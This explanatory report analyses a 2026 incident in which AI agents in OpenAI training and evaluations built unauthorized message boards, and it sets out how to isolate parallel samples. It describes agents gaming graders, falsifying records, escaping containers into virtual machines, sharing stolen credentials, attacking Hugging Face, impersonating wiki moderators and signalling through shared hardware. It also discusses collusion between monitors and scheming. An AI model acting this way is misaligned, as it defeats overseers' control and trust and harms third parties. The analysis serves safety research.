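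It is also unclear how well these results apply to other models. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on Internal Model 1 (IM1), an unreleased research model that had been trained for persistence and for working with other agents. According to OpenAI, IM1 was also trained while the first board existed. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behavior was not confined to IM1. But the published reports do not give the number of agents launched on each model, so outsiders cannot compare how readily the two models joined in.

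Much less is known about other developers. The agent posts that investigators found on a volunteer-run wiki in September also came from OpenAI's systems. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, but do not name the companies or describe what happened. Those incidents may show that the problem is common, but it is impossible to tell how closely they resemble this one without knowing whether the agents were meant to be isolated.

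## Why does reinforcement learning teach samples to communicate?

A grader scores each sample on its own work, so a sample earns nothing by helping another. Researchers who want AI agents to learn to communicate usually reward them for each other's success. *GlossoGen* (2026) traces this work to signaling games, in which a sender and a receiver share a goal. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that agents in such systems learn to send messages because training maximizes the returns of everyone who communicates. OpenAI's samples had separate tasks and scores, yet some learned to ask other samples for files and to answer such requests.

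Samples learn to communicate partly because help can raise the score of the sample that receives it, and giving help often doesn't lower the helper's score. OpenAI believes its models' tendency to help came from training them to work in teams.

### What the reward encourages

In a widely used version of the group-relative advantage, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the trainer also takes account of how widely the rewards are spread:

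A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the sample's reward, m is the group's mean reward and s is the group's standard deviation, the measure of spread. Because of the division by s, a rare success counts for more than a common one. The advantage applies to everything the sample generated, including any messages.

For example, suppose eight samples attempt one task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If only one succeeds, the mean reward m is 0.125 and the standard deviation s is about 0.33. The successful sample gets an advantage of +2.65, and each failed sample gets −0.38.

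Now suppose the successful sample leaves its answer on a shared server and one of the others copies it. Both samples get an advantage of +1.73. The copier's advantage has risen a lot, while the helper's has fallen somewhat because its success is less unusual. If all eight samples submit that answer, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero.

| Successes among eight samples | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
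|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Samples on the same task therefore compete mildly with each other, but most samples on a shared server are working on different tasks. In a batch of 32 problems with 16 samples each, only 15 of the other 511 samples, about 3%, share a given sample's problem.

Suppose the reader is one of those others, and all eight samples in its group would have failed without help, so every advantage would have been zero. A tip from the server, perhaps a missing file or a way around a broken tool, lets the reader succeed and get an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. The helper's own group is unaffected, so helping doesn't lower the helper's advantage.

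This strongly reinforces asking for help and using it, but does not directly reinforce giving it. If two samples find the same solution and only one posts it for other groups, both get the same reward, so training does not favor the one that posted. On average, a rule like this doesn't affect sharing with other groups and slightly discourages sharing within a group.

But the sample that asks for help and the sample that gives it run on the same weights. An update that makes the model more inclined to treat other samples as partners when it needs something might also make it more likely to help them when it can. We can't tell from the formula whether this happens.

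The example is only an illustration, because OpenAI's explanation of how its agents learned to communicate doesn't specify an update rule. Any method that reinforces success would also reinforce help that leads to success, although the numbers would differ from those in the example.

### How OpenAI explains the habit

In OpenAI's account, agents first left notes as memory aids or tests, and these notes alerted other agents to their presence. The timeline is consistent with this. The first file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to the package server dates from April 20, 2026, which was 22 days before the first request for help, though OpenAI does not say what the file was for.

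OpenAI believes that agents began using such notes to collaborate because of *generalization*, in which a model applies what it learned in one setting to another. A model trained with OpenAI's collaboration tool learns that working with other agents is useful. A server full of other agents' notes somewhat resembles that training setting, even though nobody has turned on the tool or given the agents a shared task.

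This would help explain generosity that the reward formula does not. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the July evaluations usually shared information and tools with no clear benefit to their own tasks. One agent reasoned that keeping a security flaw to itself might be unfair, because the others had tasks and deadlines too. Agents with identical tasks also formed teams, which the formula would mildly discourage if it applied. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been taught to collaborate in certain cases, and that this might explain why they followed one another's instructions. The outside team's remit did not allow it to pursue the idea.

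OpenAI also says that training sometimes reinforced improvised communication directly. In rare cases, agents from some models, including IM1, learned to use improvised channels even with the collaboration tool switched off.

In OpenAI's clearest examples of rewarded misbehavior, the agents worked alone. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the setup to get the original, copied it, and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed, and used them to change the timestamp. OpenAI says such probing also earned rewards and increased during one of the training runs that produced IM1.

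Those rewards may have encouraged communication indirectly, because an agent that tests everything it can reach is likely to eventually find a writable server and any notes left on it.

### The rates in one training run

After the July incident, OpenAI searched the written reasoning from one of the runs that contributed to IM1 for unauthorized communication. It found that the overall rate stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an enlarged scale, so they were presumably still a small part of the total.

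The overall rate of communication didn't go up, as it should have if training had simply taught the model to communicate more. One possible explanation is that samples looked for help only when a tool failed, and tools failed at a steady rate. Training could then have changed what samples did once they made contact. Rewards would favor the more serious exchanges, because a useful file can change a sample's score and a greeting doesn't.

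The model might also have shared more data later in the run because there was more to share, even if training had not changed its habits. By June the message board held more tools and credentials than it had in May. To rule out this explanation, OpenAI would have to test early and late versions of the model on the same server with the same notes on it.

OpenAI also chose this run because it was connected to the incident. Without the same measurements from a run whose model did not later build a message board, it is hard to tell whether a rise in serious cases is a warning sign or a common feature of training.

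### Tasks that agents can't finish

The July evaluations give a better idea of which samples look for help. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Whether models solve a task doesn't establish whether it can be solved in the way its designers intended. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. If the estimate is right, some models may have obtained correct answers on those tasks by another route.

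Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually join the board. OpenAI gave its agents different levels of *reasoning effort*, which determines how much text a model can generate while it works. Some had far more than OpenAI's products allow.

More time gives an agent more chances to come across the server. But agents that can solve their tasks tend to finish early, so those still running after several days are mostly stuck. A fair test of reasoning effort would compare agents with different budgets on the same unsolved tasks.

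Because evaluations don't update the weights, these results show when agents use the habit rather than how they acquired it. But training also has tasks that can't be solved as intended, and OpenAI says that unreliable infrastructure and small configuration errors make them difficult to rule out.

Under the group-relative formula, the model learns nothing from an unsolvable task if all eight samples in a group fail honestly. If seven try honestly and one finds a way around the obstacle, that sample gets an advantage of +2.65. The advantage would be +3.87 in a group of 16 and +7.94 in a group of 64. The model can therefore learn only workarounds from an unsolvable task, and if the workaround is to ask another agent, it learns to ask.

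*PROVE* (2026) describes a similar trap for two agents that check each other's work over ten episodes. Each may accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of how it was done. But the log runs to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only a thousand, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything. The work is correct, so the agent is told after each rejection that its verdict was wrong. This feedback favors approving work without reading the full log, even though nobody instructed the agents to collude.

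### How weight updates carry a habit forward

Wiping the first message board in July removed the agents' notes but left the weights of IM1 as they were.

Suppose one sample in a thousand looks for notes on a shared server when a tool fails. With 512 samples in each training step, this happens about once every two steps. If the search helps the sample succeed, the trainer reinforces the decision to search along with everything else the sample did. Every sample in the next step is then slightly more likely to look for notes, whatever its task. As more samples succeed this way, the trainer reinforces the habit again. A later sample can have the habit without seeing an earlier sample's note.

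A single training step is unlikely to make a model memorize an exact password, but training can make the model tend to look for passwords on shared servers in general.

IM1 had trained while the first board existed, but in July its agents put messages in directory names instead of inside files. We might expect this if training had taught the model the general idea of leaving notes for other agents, rather than a fixed procedure.

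The agent that founded the board, though, seems to have thought of communicating through cache names on the spot. Wijk and colleagues quote it as writing "Could communicate via cache names!" hours after it had started creating directories for another purpose. But training can make an idea more likely to occur to a model without leaving any memory of where the idea came from, so the transcript doesn't settle whether this one came from training.

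Closing a channel stops training from reinforcing its use, but doesn't undo earlier updates. The behavior might fade if further training changed the weights enough, and developers can also train a model to refuse unauthorized contact. On July 25, OpenAI went further and stopped training and running IM1 and the models derived from it.

Derived models are a concern because they start from weights that may already contain the habit. A habit might also spread through *distillation*, in which one model is trained on another's output. OpenAI now plans to test internal models for misalignment when it uses them as teachers in this way, even if it never releases them.

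### What controlled experiments have found

Outside researchers have tested parts of this explanation under simpler conditions. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to save results. The instructions described this store as part of the agent's own workspace and did not mention other agents.

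Two of the four agents each had half of a calculation. For example, one had to add up the digits of a number and multiply the total by a value that only the other agent could work out. With the shared store, both agents reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, they never both reached the right answer in 50 runs of either version.

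Agents read each other's entries far more often when a line in their instructions told them to check their workspace again before submitting. With this line, agents running on GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, read an entry written by another agent in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in only one run, and the rebuilt version gave the same result. Without the line, agents looked at the store only at the start, when it was empty.

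Information can pass between agents that are only saving their work and checking their notes. Reinforcement learning could reward both habits even in a sample working alone, because they help prevent mistakes. This makes OpenAI's account of how the notes began more plausible, since they could have begun without any agent trying to communicate with another.

Some models were much more likely than others to read another agent's entry. In the original experiment, GPT-5.4 did so in all 50 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40 valid runs, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. The models differed mostly in whether their agents saved anything. Across both versions of the experiment, there were 501 runs in which another agent's entry was visible, and some agent read it in 493 of them.

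Abrahamsson and colleagues also counted accidental reads. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks saved their answers under the same name. One found the other's number, decided it was wrong, and submitted its own. The wording of the instructions also mattered. When the second researcher wrote new tasks and prompts, GPT-5.4 read another agent's entry in only 2 of 33 valid runs. The experiment didn't involve training the models, so it can't show which part of their earlier training produced these habits.

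Reading a useful number is also a much smaller step than asking an unfamiliar agent for help. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would ask for help by rebuilding parts of the OpenAI incident with publicly available models. In one test, an agent needed a missing file, and simulated agents left notes suggesting that they had similar files. The researchers ran each test 64 times per model and found that agents seldom asked for help.

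When they then added a line telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate effectively with other agents, requests for help became much more common. Slocum and colleagues call this a "rudimentary approximation" of multi-agent training, which seems right. A model may ask for help because the prompt implies that it should, whereas OpenAI's explanation requires a habit that appears without any such prompt. Some agents also broke into the testing system, read the scoring code and concluded that asking for help would improve their score. The researchers excluded those runs from the results.

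The same study compared two versions of an openly available model in a test where agents could share a discovery. GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents only 2% of the time, even when there were obvious signs of them, while GLM 5.3 did so 92% of the time and often shared what it had found. Multi-agent training might explain the difference, but the comparison does not isolate it from everything else that changed between the versions.

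Agents can also learn to communicate during a task, without changes to their weights. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two language-model agents play 200 rounds of a guessing game using symbols that start with no meaning. They get feedback after every round and can see their last 20 attempts, which is enough for them to develop conventions. Agents on OpenAI's board likewise copied one another's message formats. Some of the skill they showed in July could therefore have come from reading the board rather than from training.

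Similar models may cooperate more easily. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested groups of four in a *stag hunt*, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly. When all four agents ran on different models, allowing one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. Groups made up of two same-family pairs cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages. Parallel samples usually have even more in common, but unlike the players in this game, they have no built-in reward for cooperating.

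Being able to communicate does not guarantee better results. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) found that coding agents working in parallel did worse than a single agent, even with exact instructions on what to tell each other and how. Reinforcement learning would strengthen communication only when samples used it well enough to raise a sample's score. That may be one reason OpenAI found the behavior rare in training.

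### Testing the cause

Most of the evidence for OpenAI's explanation is correlational. IM1 trained with other agents, trained while a message board existed, and later set up another board. But OpenAI also trained it to be persistent, and a persistent agent with an impossible task might have found the server anyway. IM1 was presumably also trained on a lot of human writing about leaving notes and asking for help online. OpenAI says only that it believes the behavior generalized from the collaboration tool.

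An experiment could separate these possibilities by training four copies of the same model on the same tasks, for the same length of time:

| | Private stores during training | Shared store during training |
|---|---|---|
| No collaboration training | A | B |
| Collaboration training | C | D |

The researchers would then put all four copies in a new, sealed environment with some impossible tasks and an unfamiliar shared service. They would count how often each copy read other agents' notes, asked for help, and gave help.

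If C asked for help more often than A, that would support OpenAI's explanation, because C never had an unsanctioned channel to practice on. If B asked more often than A, exposure to the shared store would be enough on its own. If all four behaved alike, persistence or something the model had learned earlier would be a better explanation. The researchers could also train a fifth copy with a shared store but skip the update for any sample that read another sample's notes. Comparing it with B would show how much of the effect depended on rewarding those samples.

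Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, use similar logic to investigate reported AI accidents. They rebuild each incident twice, removing only the supposed cause from the second version, and compare how often harm occurs. Agents running on five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs with the supposed cause and in at most 1% of runs without it. This experiment would cost far more than theirs because it would change an agent's training rather than its surroundings.

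It would also need many test runs, because requests for help are rare. Wang and colleagues calculate that a behavior absent from 30 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 11%, at the 95% confidence level. By the same method, showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,800 runs with no requests.

An easier test would use *checkpoints*, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. Researchers could give checkpoints from different stages of IM1's training the same server, notes and tasks. The results would show when the habit strengthened and whether serious cases increased only because the board had more on it, but not which part of the training was responsible. OpenAI moved the checkpoints it identified into restricted storage after the incident, so for now only OpenAI could run this test.

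## What harm could communicating samples do?

The first request that OpenAI's agents left on the training board was for a missing protein file. An agent that supplied it would have let the other finish its task, with no obvious harm to anyone. Communication does harm when it undoes something the developer was relying on, and a developer who keeps samples apart relies on that separation in several ways. The record of the 2026 incidents shows some of the resulting harms directly. The case for the others rests on arithmetic or on experiments about something slightly different.

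### Copied answers

A reward tells the trainer that a sample succeeded, but not how, so training strengthens copying just as it would strengthen good reasoning.

Suppose 16 samples attempt a problem and one solves it. Under the group-relative formula, that sample gets an advantage of +3.87. If seven others copy its answer, all eight get +1.00. The solver receives about a quarter of the reinforcement it would have had, and the copiers together receive seven times as much as the solver. If all fifteen copy it, anyone looking at the success rate will think the problem is too easy to be worth including.

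The clearest evidence of copying comes from the volunteer-run wiki. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that agents began exchanging answers there on a large scale on June 16. Agents sometimes posted answers that others used when they later received the same question. But the investigators had only what the agents left on the wiki, and they couldn't tell whether the tasks were for training or testing. If they were for training, the grader may have rewarded the copying. OpenAI's account of the July incident doesn't settle whether it did, because the copied answer that OpenAI says earned a reward came from a hidden reference program, not another agent.

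Undeserved rewards can affect a model's behavior well beyond the task that produced them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In later tests, the model showed a tendency to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went as far.

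All of this happened in simulation, with another language model generating the result of each action. Anthropic doesn't report any copying between samples, so applying the result here means assuming that a model generalizes from copying another sample's answer much as it does from other cheating. That seems plausible to me, but nobody has published a test of it.

Copied answers may also be harder for developers to screen out than other faults. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating and broken tasks. Such a review looks for faults in the environments themselves, so it could pass a sound problem even if its answer is on a server that other samples can read.

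### Pooled discoveries

Developers limit how long each sample can work, which also limits how much it can find out. Samples that share their findings can learn more than one could alone, without any of them working longer than allowed.

Imagine a task that takes five discoveries in a row, and suppose a sample has a 10% chance of making each one. A sample on its own makes all five with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With *n* samples, *k* discoveries and a probability *p* of making each, the chance that somebody completes the chain is

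isolated: 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ

sharing: (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᵏ.

An isolated sample has to get lucky at all five steps itself, whereas samples that communicate need only one of them to get lucky at each step, because the others can continue from there.

| Number of samples | Chance that any isolated sample finishes | Chance that a sharing group finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 12% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 52% |
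| 50 | 0.05% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 1% | almost 100% |

Matching the performance of fifty communicating samples would take about 367,000 isolated ones. In safety testing, a developer who ran 1,000 isolated tests would have a 99% chance of seeing no successes, and might reasonably conclude that the task was beyond the model.

The calculation assumes that every attempt is independent, that the whole group has time to try each step, and that samples share their discoveries perfectly and without overhead. Real groups are far from meeting these assumptions.

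Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because samples that run on the same weights tend to get stuck in the same places. Suppose that half of all steps are impossible for this model and that a sample completes each of the others 20% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 10%, but a sharing group of 1,000 now finishes only if all five steps are possible, which has a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. The chance that at least one of 1,000 isolated samples finishes is about 0.9%. Sharing therefore multiplies the chance of success by less than four, compared with a hundred under independence.

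File transfers between agents can also fail. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files on OpenAI's main message board and could decode 4,489 of them, about 77%. The agents may have had more or less success than the researchers. But if each of the four handovers between five steps worked 77% of the time, all four would work only about 35% of the time. One retry after each failed handover would raise that to about 80%, so a group that checks its files can recover much of the loss.

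A group can also share a false discovery. Agents on the real board convinced each other that the grader was strict, which sent hundreds of them after a safeguard that didn't exist. The calculation leaves out this kind of harm, so sharing can only help in it.

Even so, Wijk and colleagues think some of the joint work was probably beyond any single agent. For instance, the agents built shared tools for reaching the internet and learned about the grading process from agents that had already finished. They also prepared easier versions of many of the programs they were supposed to attack, apparently to substitute them for the originals, but the researchers never saw them do so.

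Other evidence suggests that single agents could complete some of the hard steps. According to OpenAI, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on July 9, and a second agent independently did the same that night. Because there was no comparable group of agents working in isolation, the incident is rather weak evidence of how much difference pooling made.

Lewis Hammond and dozens of co-authors had described the general risk in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They use the term *emergent agency* for abilities or goals that appear in a group of AI systems although no member has them. The report mainly classifies risks and doesn't estimate how likely this one is. It explains why testing agents one at a time might miss a danger, and the five-step example shows how much such testing could miss.

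### Goals and instructions that spread

Agents that communicate can adopt one another's goals, which OpenAI lists among four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the July incident. Developers train models to act on instructions they read as text, and messages from other agents also arrive as text. One agent wrote that its task had been a hacking challenge but that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. On another occasion, an agent preparing to copy data from Hugging Face asked the rest to hold off. Others reasoned that they should wait for its go-ahead or ask its permission, although it had no more authority than they did.

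A goal can spread through a group much as an infection does. Let R be the average number of agents that each adopter recruits. If each adopter approaches three others, who each agree half the time, R is 1.5, and the tenth round of recruiting alone brings in about 58 agents. If they agree only 30% of the time, R is 0.9, and the goal reaches 1/(1 − R) = 10 agents on average, including the first, before it dies out.

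A modest increase in caution can therefore stop a goal from spreading when each agent contacts only a few others. On a public board, a goal can spread even if almost every reader rejects it. If 1,200 agents read a message and one in a thousand adopts its goal and posts a message of its own, R is 1.2. Growth would slow as fewer agents were left to recruit, but teaching a model to be wary of its peers should still work far better when few of them can reach it.

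The July record doesn't show how much of this spreading was persuasion, because most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face seem to have expected to benefit from it. The agent that dropped its objection after a peer told it to go ahead is better evidence of influence. Such cases show that a message can change an agent's behavior, but not how often this happens.

Agents can also use the same channel to object. One agent said on the board that it would not take part in running code on Hugging Face's servers, calling this unethical and outside its task. OpenAI also says that some agents took destructive actions to stop the transfer of private data. Their aim may have been good, but nobody at OpenAI had authorized these actions either, and the company had no more control over the agents resisting the attack than over those carrying it out.

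A shared channel can also let in outsiders. The wiki was public, so a stranger could have left instructions there for the agents to find, and an agent would have had trouble checking who wrote them. The agents themselves impersonated the site's moderators, according to collusion.wiki's investigators.

### Knowledge that outlives its finder

A shared store keeps a sample's discoveries after the developer has stopped it, so another sample can take them up hours or weeks later.

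In the five-step example, suppose only ten samples run each week. If those ten share a store, they have a 12% chance of completing the chain. If the store keeps its contents, fifty samples have contributed to it after five weeks, and the chance is 97%. If the developer wipes the store every week, each group starts again, and the chance that at least one of the five groups succeeds is about 46%. Regular wiping helps a good deal, but it doesn't replace keeping samples apart during the week.

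OpenAI's agents did inherit work in this way. The Hugging Face logins that one agent posted on July 10 became available to agents in later evaluations, and a separate evaluation reused a production credential that an earlier agent had recovered. According to OpenAI's timeline, the package server also issued the agents access tokens on July 9 that were valid for a year and so could have lasted much longer than the agents themselves.

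Cleaning up also takes more than deleting messages. The part of the package server that held the main board contained about 20 million files and directories. Only about 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of files that agents had posted. Wijk and colleagues examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher. These entries did not look like deliberate communication, but the vast majority seemed related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. An agent that later found them might have learned from them, whether or not anyone intended that.

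When someone else owns the store, the developer may have to rely on them. A moderator of the German-language wiki began deleting the agents' pages. Xinhua reports that some agents responded by making backup copies, apparently named so that the moderator would delete them last.

The evidence for this harm is unusually direct, since anyone with access to the logs can see a later agent using what an earlier one left. Because the messages persisted, Wijk and colleagues were also able to reconstruct much of July's events by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. If the agents had used a channel that kept no record, they would have found it harder to pass on their discoveries, but the investigators would have had far less evidence.

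### Scores that no longer describe one model

Developers use evaluations to judge what a model can do and which safeguards it needs. If samples share their work, the score measures the ability of a group of unknown size, and readers may mistake it for the ability of one model.

Wijk and colleagues believe the agents in the July evaluation could have achieved a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had worked out on the board. No model had come close to finishing the test. The perfect score would have come entirely from one shortcut that a few agents found and confirmed, so it would have revealed almost nothing about how well a single agent could exploit the flaws.

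Communication can also lower a score, as it may have done when agents gave up their chance of passing to run experiments for the group. A developer can't correct for communication by subtracting a fixed amount from the score, because the score could be too high or too low.

Sharing also makes a score less precise than it looks. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 attempts, in groups of 50 that share notes, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by

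1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8.

The evaluation then contains about as much information as 93 independent attempts, so the true margin of error is more than three times as wide as one calculated for 1,000 independent attempts. I chose the correlation for illustration, and nobody has published one for the July agents.

The wiki agents may be another example. If their tasks were tests rather than training, the answers they passed along distorted the test results.

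A developer may well want to know what a group of agents can do, especially if it sells products in which agents work together. But it needs to measure this deliberately, with a known number of agents and a known communication channel, and compare the result with a score from agents working alone.

### Copies that check each other

Researchers in *AI control* study how people can get useful work from a model that may be trying to undermine them. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July incident, co-wrote *AI Control*, an influential 2023 paper on the subject. People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so overseers often need other models, sometimes copies of the same one, to check the work. Their checks are useful only if they judge independently.

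Suppose three reviewers each miss a dangerous action 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.1% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, or agree to cover for one another, all three miss it 10% of the time, so the second and third reviewers add nothing. These two problems call for different remedies. Reviewers built on a different model might not share the blind spots. Cutting communication addresses cooperation, at least where the models need messages to cooperate.

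The July investigation had a mild version of this problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, was one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading so much about agents working together might make the analysis agents more inclined to collude. The analysis agents sympathized with the agents they studied, which shows that a reviewer can lose some of its independence even if it has no agreement with the agents it reviews and only reads their transcripts.

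Eric Drexler was more hopeful in his 2022 essay *Applying superintelligence without collusion*. He argued that very capable AI systems would not inevitably cooperate against people, because collusion needs favorable conditions and developers largely control them. Developers can use many different systems instead of a few similar ones, give them competing roles, and limit what they remember and say to each other. If these measures make collusion fragile, people can use even very powerful AI systems to check one another.

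Parallel samples start from nearly the opposite position. They share the same weights, and a common server can give them a memory and a way to communicate. In July, many also shared a goal, since any general way of fooling the grader would have helped them all. This doesn't refute Drexler's argument, which is about systems that people have arranged carefully, but a developer can rely on that argument only by creating the conditions it requires, including keeping samples apart.

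The incident raises one difficulty for his view. Using AI systems to check one another works best if some of them will expose misconduct. The July agents that disapproved of the attack mostly left it alone, and none reported it to a person. But nobody had assigned them to look for misconduct, and a model trained and assigned to do so might behave quite differently.

OpenAI holds that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, which is compatible with both Drexler and Hammond. Hammond and colleagues describe three failures: collusion, in which agents cooperate where people don't want them to; conflict between agents; and *miscoordination*, in which agents with compatible goals still fail to work together. Better communication could reduce the harm from miscoordination.

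Limiting communication to an approved tool, as OpenAI tries to do, deals with some of the harms better than others. If the developer knows that agents are working as a team, it can reward them as a team and report their score as a team's score. But agents can pass a bad instruction through an approved tool as easily as through an unapproved one, and a team that pools its discoveries may still do things that no member could do alone. Even when the developer knows which agents are communicating, someone still has to check what they tell each other and what they can do with it.

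### Cooperation for reward and scheming

The published evidence supports the conclusion that the July agents were mostly trying to pass their tasks, though they cooperated on a large scale and tried to deceive a grader. It does not establish *scheming*, in which a model hides goals its developers would reject and behaves well until it can act on them.

The best evidence concerns the agents' attempts to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed a clear interest in falsifying records, and that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified ones. In the cases they saw, agents that gave a reason said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

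The agents also seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, where they often explained the deception openly. This is only modest evidence against a hidden plan, because at least one agent wondered whether anyone was recording its thoughts, and an agent that expects no readers has little reason to hide anything.

The falsified records could still mislead people, whatever the agents intended. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different sets of logs. All the alterations Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, though they acknowledge that subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

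Reward doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some helped others in ways that set back their own tasks. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering access, credentials and other things that might be useful to the group. I think this finding comes closest to the worry about scheming, since access is useful for almost any goal. For a while, a group collecting credentials to fool a grader might look just like one collecting them for a hidden purpose.

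The reasoning that investigators have read favors the first explanation. But the outside team studied events only through July 13, and agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters by July 19. The team's investigation also didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The incident therefore doesn't show that the agents were scheming over the long term, but the investigation wasn't designed to rule that out.

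Cooperation for reward can be dangerous even without scheming. Anthropic's deliberately mistrained model was willing to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. A model like that could cause serious harm without any long-term ambition if it were given a badly designed task and the means to act.

The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. If agents cooperate to get past impossible tasks, then removing those tasks and repairing the graders should take away much of their motive. A scheming model would keep its hidden goal after those repairs, and might behave especially well whenever it thought someone was checking. Researchers could look for scheming by giving agents a shared channel and tasks they can easily finish honestly, then seeing what they still use the channel for.

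## How do developers restrict communication between samples?

During the July evaluations, OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet or to one another's sandboxes, but they could all reach the package server and found a way to reach both through it. A developer who wants samples to work alone therefore has to consider everything a sample can access between its launch and its deletion.

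OpenAI and Anthropic describe their measures only in outline, but their accounts, combined with ordinary security practice, are enough to show where the barriers around a sample belong.

### From launch to deletion

Each sample starts in a sandbox. Before July 2026, each of OpenAI's runs had its own *container*, an isolated set of programs that may share the core of an operating system with other containers. A *virtual machine* separates samples more thoroughly because it simulates a whole computer with its own operating system, so samples in different virtual machines can't reach one another's files or memory through a shared system. In July, two agents escaped their containers and took control of the virtual machines around them, so putting several samples' containers in one virtual machine does not separate them very well.

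Separate virtual machines can still reach the same network services, and they may share a physical processor. OpenAI's red-teaming agents exchanged secrets through a shared processor. Giving every sample its own hardware would prevent this, but AI Engineer (2026) lists throughput across parallel samples as the performance goal for research sandboxes, which is a reason to run many samples on each machine. The software that runs virtual machines can also have flaws. Engadget reports that OpenAI's red-teaming agents escaped from their virtual machines, and that OpenAI has since disclosed and fixed vulnerabilities in several virtual machine products.

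The sample then needs credentials for the services it uses. OpenAI's old arrangement gave many workloads the same login, so investigators could not tell samples apart in the login records. A safer credential belongs to a single sample, permits only what the task requires and expires when the sample stops. Samples then have no shared account through which to communicate, and investigators can trace each request. Expiry also makes slow channels less useful, since a password that takes two hours to send is useless if it expires after one hour.

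Credentials protect a service only if it requires them. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads on July 5 and 6, but according to OpenAI's timeline, by July 9 the rebuilt server was issuing year-long access tokens to agents that had not logged in. Agents may also find other people's logins on the internet, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic asks outside organizations that run cybersecurity evaluations to keep the keys for its models outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot copy them.

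Many tasks require software packages. OpenAI's mirror kept a copy of each package a sample requested, so one sample's request could change what others saw. If the developer fills a read-only store in advance, samples can't change it, and the server doesn't need to contact the internet. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that OpenAI's agents didn't need a server that fetches packages on demand. He suggested that they instead ask an outside person or another agent to put the package in a read-only location. An agent doing this would communicate with many samples, so it would have to avoid passing on anything they had written.

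A read-only store also prevents tampering. In July, an agent got the package server to store the agent's file under a trusted file's name, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. A low-bandwidth channel remains, since heavy use by one sample may slow the store for the others.

The sample needs somewhere to save files while it works. Private storage closes the route that the message boards used. In tests by Abrahamsson and colleagues, it also stopped agents from picking up each other's results. But private files may be on the same physical disk. Tom's Hardware reports that two of OpenAI's red-teaming agents signaled to each other through shared storage, where one agent's activity changed the speed the other measured.

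The sample's answer and transcript also have to leave the sandbox, and they should go somewhere other samples can't read. According to The Indian Express's summary, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in write-once storage, which also protects them from later changes.

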